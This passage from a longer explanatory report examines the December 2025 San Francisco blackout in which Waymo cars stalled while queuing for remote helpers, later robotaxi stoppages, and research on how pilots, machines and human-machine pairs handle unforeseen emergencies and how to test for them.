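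Raising the threshold whenever the queue is long is risky, because the emergency may also make mistakes more harmful. If a junction is dark and full of pedestrians, the harm from a mistake, C, may double, which halves the threshold.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote helper that it can go, and waits for a reply.

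Waymo (2026) gave its account in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city replied in February with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first lights go dark. Waymo reports no notable problems for the first few hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
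| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | The city sends out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters are called to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
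| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop the car could not end without outside help. The total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, not only by dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops.

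More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to fetch the car. The 96% would include a car that blocked a street for 40 minutes and then drove away, so it doesn't show that the stops were short. Waymo has not published how long they lasted. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That count could include some of the same stops, since a car could wait a long time and then cross.

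The city counted 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. So the people trying to get the stopped cars moved were also waiting in a queue. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

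Most of the reports came after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides, but the cars still had to reach a depot or parking place, and many probably had to cross more dark junctions on the way.

#### What went wrong

Waymo blames the surge in requests. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports instead that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Requests could reach the helpers only over a working connection, so lost contact can't explain everything, though it may have affected some cars. Neither explanation fits the car at the substation well, because it was already in the way at 2:20 pm, long before the surge.

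Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo's explanation partly supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, when few cars could ask at once, and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

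### A queue with invented rates

To see how such a queue behaves, suppose 829 cars are in the area at once and each asks a question after every four minutes of driving. Each answer takes 30 seconds, and 70 helpers are available. The question rate and answer time are invented, but the number of helpers is close to the real one. Waymo (2026) said in February that about 70 were on duty at any time, though they served its whole fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

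The helpers can give 70 ÷ 0.5 = 140 answers a minute. With no queue, each car would ask every 4.5 minutes, which makes 184 requests a minute, so a queue forms. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting asks nothing new. It settles when

number of cars = answers per minute × (minutes driving + minutes waiting + minutes being answered)

829 = 140 × (4 + wait + 0.5).

The wait is then about 1.4 minutes. At any moment, about 560 cars are driving, 70 are being helped and 200 are waiting, so nearly a third of the fleet is stopped.

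| Situation | Wait for a helper | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.4 minutes | 269 |
| Each answer takes 60 seconds | 6.8 minutes | 549 |
| 100 helpers | Almost none | 92 |
| Regional notice, so each car asks after 20 minutes of driving | Almost none | 20 |

In the second row, doubling the time per answer makes the wait almost five times as long. Answer times could easily double in a real emergency, because unfamiliar scenes take longer to judge.

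The last row is for a fleet in which every car has been told that the power is out in a particular district. A single car at a dark traffic light can't easily tell whether the light has failed or its camera has missed something, but after the notice, dark lights in that district are expected. That lowers p, so the car has less reason to ask for help. In this example, cutting requests per minute of driving by just over a quarter would nearly clear the queue.

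Waymo says it can now mark a region as having a blackout, and that an alert notifies its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Both changes address an emergency that has already happened. An alert for a sudden increase in total requests would also work in an emergency that nobody foresaw.

The order in which helpers answer the cars also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so helpers may need to free particular cars first. He also suspects that the industry manages its queues badly. If ten of the 200 waiting cars were blocking emergency vehicles, answering them first would delay the rest by only about four seconds. Identifying those ten is harder. At a hearing in March, city departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" messages into its software, but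 its representative would not commit to that, KQED reports.

### From blackout to flood

The next large stoppage in San Francisco had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic jam after a fireworks display, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). Several ran out of battery and had to be towed, so for them, waiting was a safe state only while the charge lasted. The mayor then asked for statewide rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). At least a hundred robotaxis from another company, Baidu, also stopped in traffic in a Chinese city in April, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

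On 18 November 2026, central San Francisco had almost as much rain in a day as it normally gets in all of November. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Even so, at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets, and the company paused its service at about 11 am. Staff took half an hour to move one passenger's car from a flooded junction into the right-hand lane.

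Shorter queues for help would have made less difference in the November flood than in the blackout. When traffic lights are out, a helper can usually solve the problem by telling the car to go, but in a flood there may be no safe way forward, and the car stays where it is however quickly the helper replies. In the spring, the cars had made the opposite mistake and driven into the water. Waymo then tightened its weather limits, which may have made the cars more likely to stop in November, but no one has shown this.

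Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that, with more storms forecast the following week, Waymo stopped the service at 4 am on Monday, before the worst of the weather. This was deferral by the whole fleet in advance, which avoids the queue. It means giving up many rides, and it works only for emergencies that can be forecast, which rules out earthquakes.

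### What a remote helper sees and lacks

A remote helper sees only what the cameras and other sensors transmit. A driver in the car would also have watched the road for the last five minutes, and could open the window or get out and look. The helper joins partway through the situation, has perhaps half a minute to respond, and isn't at risk if the car crashes.

Most remote helpers answer a question or suggest a route, and the car's software does the driving. In February, Waymo told Congress that it had never used remote driving on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of its staff could move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but by then they had done so only in training. It is unclear whether they used this method on the flooded car in November.

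*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, collects answers from seven companies. The average one-way delay between car and helper ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those overseas. The senator's office treats these delays as a serious risk, and they could be one if a helper approved a gap in traffic that had already closed. For a stationary car, a quarter of a second matters much less than a minute in a queue for a helper. All seven companies refused to say how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders can't calculate how long the queue would be.

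#### Does the helper know better?

An experiment with a simulated robot suggests that this depends heavily on who the helper is. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a robot as it explored four tunnels. They could step in once per tunnel, by giving the robot a point to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

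| Group | People | When they stepped in | Result compared with the robot alone | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 11 | Earliest | No clear difference | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 11 | Later | Better | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | Later | Better | 6.8 |

The novices were as confident as the experts, although on average the robot did no better with novices' help than without it. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the problem. Experts more often gave the robot time to free itself. In another tunnel, the robot did better without help, because it went wrong only near the end and most people had stepped in before then.

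There were only five experts, and only 19 participants rated their confidence. The analysis also seems to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person did four, so the differences are less certain than the published statistics suggest. The result is still a warning to a company that plans to bring in extra helpers during a surge. Helpers who are new to the work may shorten the queue without improving the decisions, and the company won't be able to tell from how confident they are.

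Most participants, especially novices, preferred that the robot ask for help rather than leave them to notice trouble themselves. This spares people from watching for hours, which they do badly, but it also means they know less about the situation when the robot asks.

Ships controlled from shore raise the same difficulty. In some designs, one operator follows the incoming information and decides whether to take over, while another stands by until the system asks. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, find that potentially unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. This shows where operators could go wrong, but not how often they do. An operator who has only been standing by faces a handover and an emergency at the same time.

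#### When the advice is wrong

Wrong answers from helpers have led cars to break traffic laws. According to the senator's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a helper. In January 2024, another Waymo car ran a red light in San Francisco after a helper gave it a wrong instruction, and a moped rider fell.

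The companies say their cars reject dangerous advice. A car can do this when its sensors contradict the advice, for example if the suggested path leads into a wall. But this protection is weakest for the questions where a person's help is most needed. A car asks whether a bus is loading children because it can't tell, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

A car can also reject correct advice. Smith said that helpers in the blackout may have suggested ways out that the cars would not accept. Waymo's later explanation doesn't mention this, but designers should test for it, because a helper who can only advise cannot free a car that rejects the advice.

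### Four checks before relying on a helper

The first check is for correlated demand, when many cars need help at once for the same reason. Figures from an average day don't show this, so the buyer should ask how often cars request help, how long an answer takes and how many helpers could serve one city at its busiest hour, then calculate the wait if every car there met the same problem. It is worth repeating the calculation with answers that take twice as long.

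Next, somebody should test where the cars stop when the connection to a whole district is cut. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. Whether or not he is right about the rules, the test would show what the cars do. It should also include the company's hotline, since police and firefighters need to reach the company in the same emergency. Since July 2026, California law has required that a person answer first responders within 30 seconds.

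A surge staffing plan needs to state how many helpers will be added and how quickly. At the March hearing, Waymo said that it had improved its ability to add staff but gave no figures. In December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, so helpers who take an hour to arrive would have been too late. Helpers should also practise on unfamiliar scenes beforehand, and some should work in another region in case the disaster cuts off the main centre. Mary Cummings told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that federal rules should require backup remote operations. She and Koopman want extra permit conditions for large fleets.

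The machine also needs a safe default for when nobody answers its request for help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says its trucks would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if they got no reply. This is only the company's description, but it is the right kind of default. Waiting in place is a poor default for a car in a traffic lane, because the car blocks traffic until someone answers. A car approaching a junction where the traffic lights are out could instead stop before entering, ask for help, and give the helper a fixed time to answer, such as a minute. Without an answer by then, the car would take its turn if its sensors showed a clear path, or turn off the road and park if they did not.

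## Training and testing for events nobody listed

A company can check in advance whether its cars park themselves when no helper answers, but not how they would behave in an emergency nobody has imagined, because whoever writes an event into a test has already foreseen it. Testers can still keep the event secret from the person or machine they are testing, which allows three useful kinds of test.

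| What the testers hide | What they can measure | What is still familiar |
|---|---|---|
| When and how a known event will happen | The response to surprise | The fault and its remedy |
| A whole family of faults | How well the person or machine copes without a stored answer | The testers could imagine the fault |
| The usual symptoms of a fault | Whether a wrong first explanation gets corrected | Each fault taken separately |

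Training, like testing, can't cover every situation. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that "if this, then do that" checklists will eventually fall short because advanced aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to work through. They want training to make pilots more adaptable, but acknowledge that adaptability is hard to teach and measure.

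### Pilots who know the drill

In 2013 Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a simulator study of 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. The three events they used were a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, all of which airlines rehearse regularly. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the events came as they do in training. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same events came in unfamiliar circumstances, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

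Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency. A pilot who knows an engine is about to fail only has to carry out the response. But the unfamiliar versions may also have been harder to fly, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of surprise.

The stall experiment mentioned earlier comes closer to isolating it, because the expected and unexpected stalls were the same. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) created the surprise by telling each pilot that a session on sensory illusions had begun, and asking him to look away and rate his motion sickness just as the stall started. The table shows how many pilots carried out each step of the recovery properly. The effect size is the difference divided by the usual spread between people, and researchers generally call 0.5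 medium and 0.8 large.

| Step | Stall expected | Stall a surprise | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic thrust first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
| Push far enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

No pilot completed more steps when surprised than when not surprised. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, partly because the pilots were looking away. They reported far more surprise but only slightly more anxiety, so expecting the wrong thing probably hurt their performance more than anxiety did.

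All 20 pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Many also missed steps when they expected the stall, because they had practised only briefly. Fully trained pilots might therefore be less affected by surprise.

### Practising without a script

The same team tested a remedy in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in 14 short runs on a simulated light aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Ten pilots knew what would fail and repeated the same few failures in blocks. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and the timing, wind and order of the failures kept changing.

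In the main test, the right engine gradually lost power and then the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures, but never together and never through to a landing. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control in the air. At low speed, too much power from the good engine makes an aircraft in this condition roll. Once the pilots had slowed to that point, the varied group used 19% of full throttle on average and the predictable group 56%, an effect size of about 1.3.

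Varied practice did not clearly help pilots with an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator that read lower and lower after take-off. Pilots in both groups took roughly two minutes to identify the problem. With ten pilots in each group, the test would have shown only a large difference. Still, the two results together suggest that varied practice taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust. That would help with a new combination of the faults they had practised, but not with a fault of another kind. The tests came soon after the practice, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

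Other studies of training had mixed results. Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, tested 40 crews from a large US airline, half of them trained to handle startle. Each crew flew one of two scenarios, and the trained crews did better in both. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, one scenario copied the iced-over speed probes of Air France 447. The industry knew that failure well by then, so the result is evidence more about startle than about novelty. *Negative transfer of training*, a later comparison of two ways to teach stall recovery, found few significant differences between them.

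Pilots may also overlook an unfamiliar use of familiar controls. Gawron and Jones (2002) report that all 40 pilots in their study recovered from a wind-shear upset, and attribute this to training. But when a faulty rudder or aileron caused a roll, very few pilots thought to stop it by using more thrust on one side than the other. The DC-10 crew over Iowa in 1989 had to steer in much the same way.

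By 2015, European and American regulators were recommending that airlines include surprise when they train pilots to recover from stalls and other upsets. Surprise is hard to arrange because pilots will expect it if every session contains one, and pilots who have done the session can tell their colleagues what happens in it.

### Hiding the cause

The fuel-leak test by Mohrmann and colleagues, in which a computer fault masked the leak, is a good model for testing with misleading symptoms. They invited pilots to an "observation study" and ran all the sessions within a week, so crews had little time to discuss them with each other. The flight papers also listed an irrelevant hydraulic defect as a decoy.

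They scored what each crew achieved as well as how it behaved. One measure compared the distance the crew would have flown to its chosen airport with the shortest possible diversion, starting from the point when the crew had enough information to divert. A crew could therefore score well without ever identifying the leak, which is appropriate for a novel emergency. The best crew would have flown 6% further than necessary and the worst 49%.

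### Withholding a family of faults from a machine

Engineers can design a fair surprise test more easily for a machine than for a person, because they control most of what the machine has learned from. They can withhold a family of faults from its training in four steps.

1. Sort the known faults into families by physical cause. Withholding a valve that sticks shut is a weak test if the training data still include one that sticks half-open.
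2. Remove one family from everything the system uses, including the training examples, the calibration data, the list of permitted answers, the procedures and any stored past cases.
3. Fix all the thresholds, then test the system on a mixture of healthy running, listed faults and the withheld family.
4. Put that family back, remove another, retrain the system and repeat the test.

People often take shortcuts at the second step, which can inflate the results, as it did for one of the image detectors described earlier.

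Testers can't take the second step with a language model that somebody else has already trained. They could still remove the list of fault types that Wang and colleagues gave their agents, and use an invented machine with parts that no real machine has. They would have to keep the design unpublished, or the next model might learn it.

#### Three scores instead of one

Testers should record separately whether the system detected the withheld fault, whether it avoided naming a listed cause, and whether its first action was safe. In an invented example, two systems each face 1,000 faults, including 50 from a withheld family.

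| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults named correctly, of 950 | 923 | 892 |
| Withheld faults it declined to name, of 50 | 0 | 31 |
| **Overall score** | **92.3%** | **92.3%** |
| Withheld faults detected, of 50 | 48 | 45 |
| Withheld faults with a safe first action, of 50 | 12 | 43 |

The overall scores are identical, but system A misidentified every withheld fault as a listed one. It detected slightly more of the withheld faults than system B, but usually responded to them dangerously. System B's first action was safe in at least 12 cases where it had not declined to name a cause. A system with the wrong diagnosis can still choose a cautious action, such as reducing power.

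A system could score perfectly on declining to name unlisted faults by answering "unknown" to everything, and on safety by shutting down at the slightest disturbance. So the results should also include how often it declines to name a listed fault and how often it shuts down a healthy plant.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a safe first action. One way is to apply the action in a simulator that contains the withheld fault and see whether any safety function gets worse. This simulator has to be separate from the one the system uses to check its own plans, which does not include the fault.

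#### Counting families, not cases

Fifty cases from one family show how the system handles that family, but they reveal little about the next one. To judge how it will handle new kinds of fault, testers have to count families. Suppose a system passes on all ten families they withhold. If it would really fail on a share f of families, the chance of ten passes in a row is

(1 − f)¹⁰.

This stays above 5% until f reaches about 26%, so passing all ten tests is still compatible with failing on one family in four.

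Even this calculation assumes that the ten families are a random sample of the faults the system will meet, but engineers chose them from faults they already knew. The failure rate on faults nobody has imagined could be higher, and no test can put an upper bound on it.

### Person, machine and pair

Buyers often see a comparison between people with a new system and people without it. They can't tell from this whether people with the system do better than the system alone. To find out, testers need to run the same emergencies with a person alone, the system alone and the two together, giving each the same information and time.

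In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average the pairs did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an effect size of 0.23. Pairs tended to outperform the better of the two when people alone did better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI alone did better. Most of the experiments involved ordinary judgements rather than emergencies. They also dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI was much weaker than current systems.

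A simple calculation shows why pairs can do worse. Suppose that people alone correctly diagnose 40% of unlisted faults, a machine alone diagnoses 10%, and their successes are independent. Both are right in 4% of cases and exactly one is right in 42%. If s is how often the person picks the right answer when only one is right, the pair's score is

4% + s × 42%.

| How often the person picks the right answer, s | Pair's score |
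|---|---|
| 50%, by tossing a coin | 25% |
| 86% | 40%, the same as the person alone |
| 100% | 46% |

The person has to judge the machine's answers very well just to do no worse with it than without it. If the machine shows the same confidence for listed and unlisted faults, the person has little basis for judging its answers.

The formula leaves out cases in which the person and machine succeed together but neither would have alone. Such cases are probably the best reason to pair a person with a machine in a novel emergency. For example, the person might see fuel streaming from a wing, and the machine might work out which tanks it could be coming from. A multiple-choice test would miss this benefit because it gives neither of them a chance to collect new evidence.

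Neither of the two most relevant recent experiments compared people alone, automation alone and the two together. The 2025 study of a simulated formaldehyde plant compared people with and without an AI aid, but didn't test the AI alone. The 2026 study of a robot exploring tunnels compared the robot alone with the robot and a human supervisor, but didn't test a person driving the robot unaided. Neither study withheld a family of faults until the test, so they don't settle which arrangement is best when a fault is new to both the people and the automation.

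### The rescues nobody counts

Unlike experiments, field records cover real emergencies, but they underrepresent the ones that crews handle well. Investigators write long reports about crashes and usually nothing about a flight on which the crew dealt with a problem and landed on time.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, compares the missing data on successes in airline safety with a problem from the Second World War. Analysts mapped the bullet holes in returning bombers to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the places without holes mattered more, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

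Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents. That figure doesn't count the accidents pilots prevent, yet people use it to argue for replacing pilots with automation. According to a working group that Holbrook and colleagues cite, crews have to respond to a malfunction on 20% of flights.

#### NASA's estimate

NASA researchers have estimated that pilots intervene about 157,000 times for every error that contributes to an accident, according to BALPA's *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety*. BALPA, the British pilots' union, has an interest in the figure. The estimate can be reproduced from approximate worldwide totals for airline jets from 2007 to 2016.

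| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Flights | 244 million |
| Flights with a malfunction needing the crew (20%) | 48.8 million |
| Accidents | 388 |
| Accidents involving human error (80%) | 310 |
| Interventions per such accident | 48.8 million ÷ 310 ≈ 157,000 |

This figure counts interventions. It would equal the number of accidents prevented only if every malfunction would otherwise have caused one, and then one flight in five would crash without its pilots, which is not believable. Nobody knows what share of interventions prevented an accident. If it were one in 1,000, pilots would prevent about 157 accidents for each one that involves their error. If it were one in 157,000, they would prevent as many accidents as they contribute to.

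The estimate also leaves out rescues that had nothing to do with a malfunction. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the North American pilots' union, mentions bad weather and potential conflicts on the runway. Some omissions would count against pilots, because the estimate ignores their errors that a colleague or an automatic warning caught in time.

Better counts would be hard to collect. Pilots and controllers told NASA's researchers that they saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, which discourages them from reporting it. Flight recorders show what happened but not why. In one analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, only 12.4% fully followed the published altitudes and route for their arrival. Some crews may have deviated to avoid a storm and others out of habit, and investigators would need to ask them to find out.

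#### Automation's quiet saves

Records also miss the successes of automation. If an A320 loses one hydraulic system and switches to the others as designed, the passengers notice nothing and nobody records that the computer may have prevented an accident. An autopilot also corrects thousands of small disturbances on an ordinary flight, some of which might otherwise have grown. A fair comparison needs to include unrecorded successes by both pilots and automation, because adding only the pilots' rescues would replace the bias against people with one against automation.

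Often the person and the machine both deserve credit for a rescue. If an automatic warning sounds and the pilot then climbs away from a mountain, a count of rescues by pilots and a count of rescues by machines could each include the event.

*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* explains that hardly any figures exist on how many accidents crews avert. Simulators can help fill this gap, because researchers can repeat an event with the crew or the automation removed. NASA and the FAA used a Boeing 737-800 simulator to measure what pilots contribute during a hydraulic failure. Researchers could take a random sample of real malfunctions and replay each one with the crew acting, with only the automation acting and with neither. The results would depend on how well the simulator reproduced each malfunction, so they would be least reliable for novel malfunctions.

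### Evidence to ask for

Anyone who claims that people or machines handle the unforeseen better should be able to produce most of the following.

- **Proof that the event was a surprise.** For people, this means a cover story and a check afterwards that it worked. For machines, it means a record of everything the testers removed before training.
- **Results for each withheld family,** with the number of families as well as the number of cases.
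- **Separate scores** for detecting the fault, declining to name a cause and acting safely, along with the rate of needless shutdowns.
- **All three arrangements** on the same emergencies: person alone, machine alone and both together.
- **The worst results as well as the average.** The fuel-leak crews all held the same qualification, and one of them would have run out of fuel.
- **Field records that count successes on both sides,** with a stated method for deciding what would have happened if nobody had stepped in.
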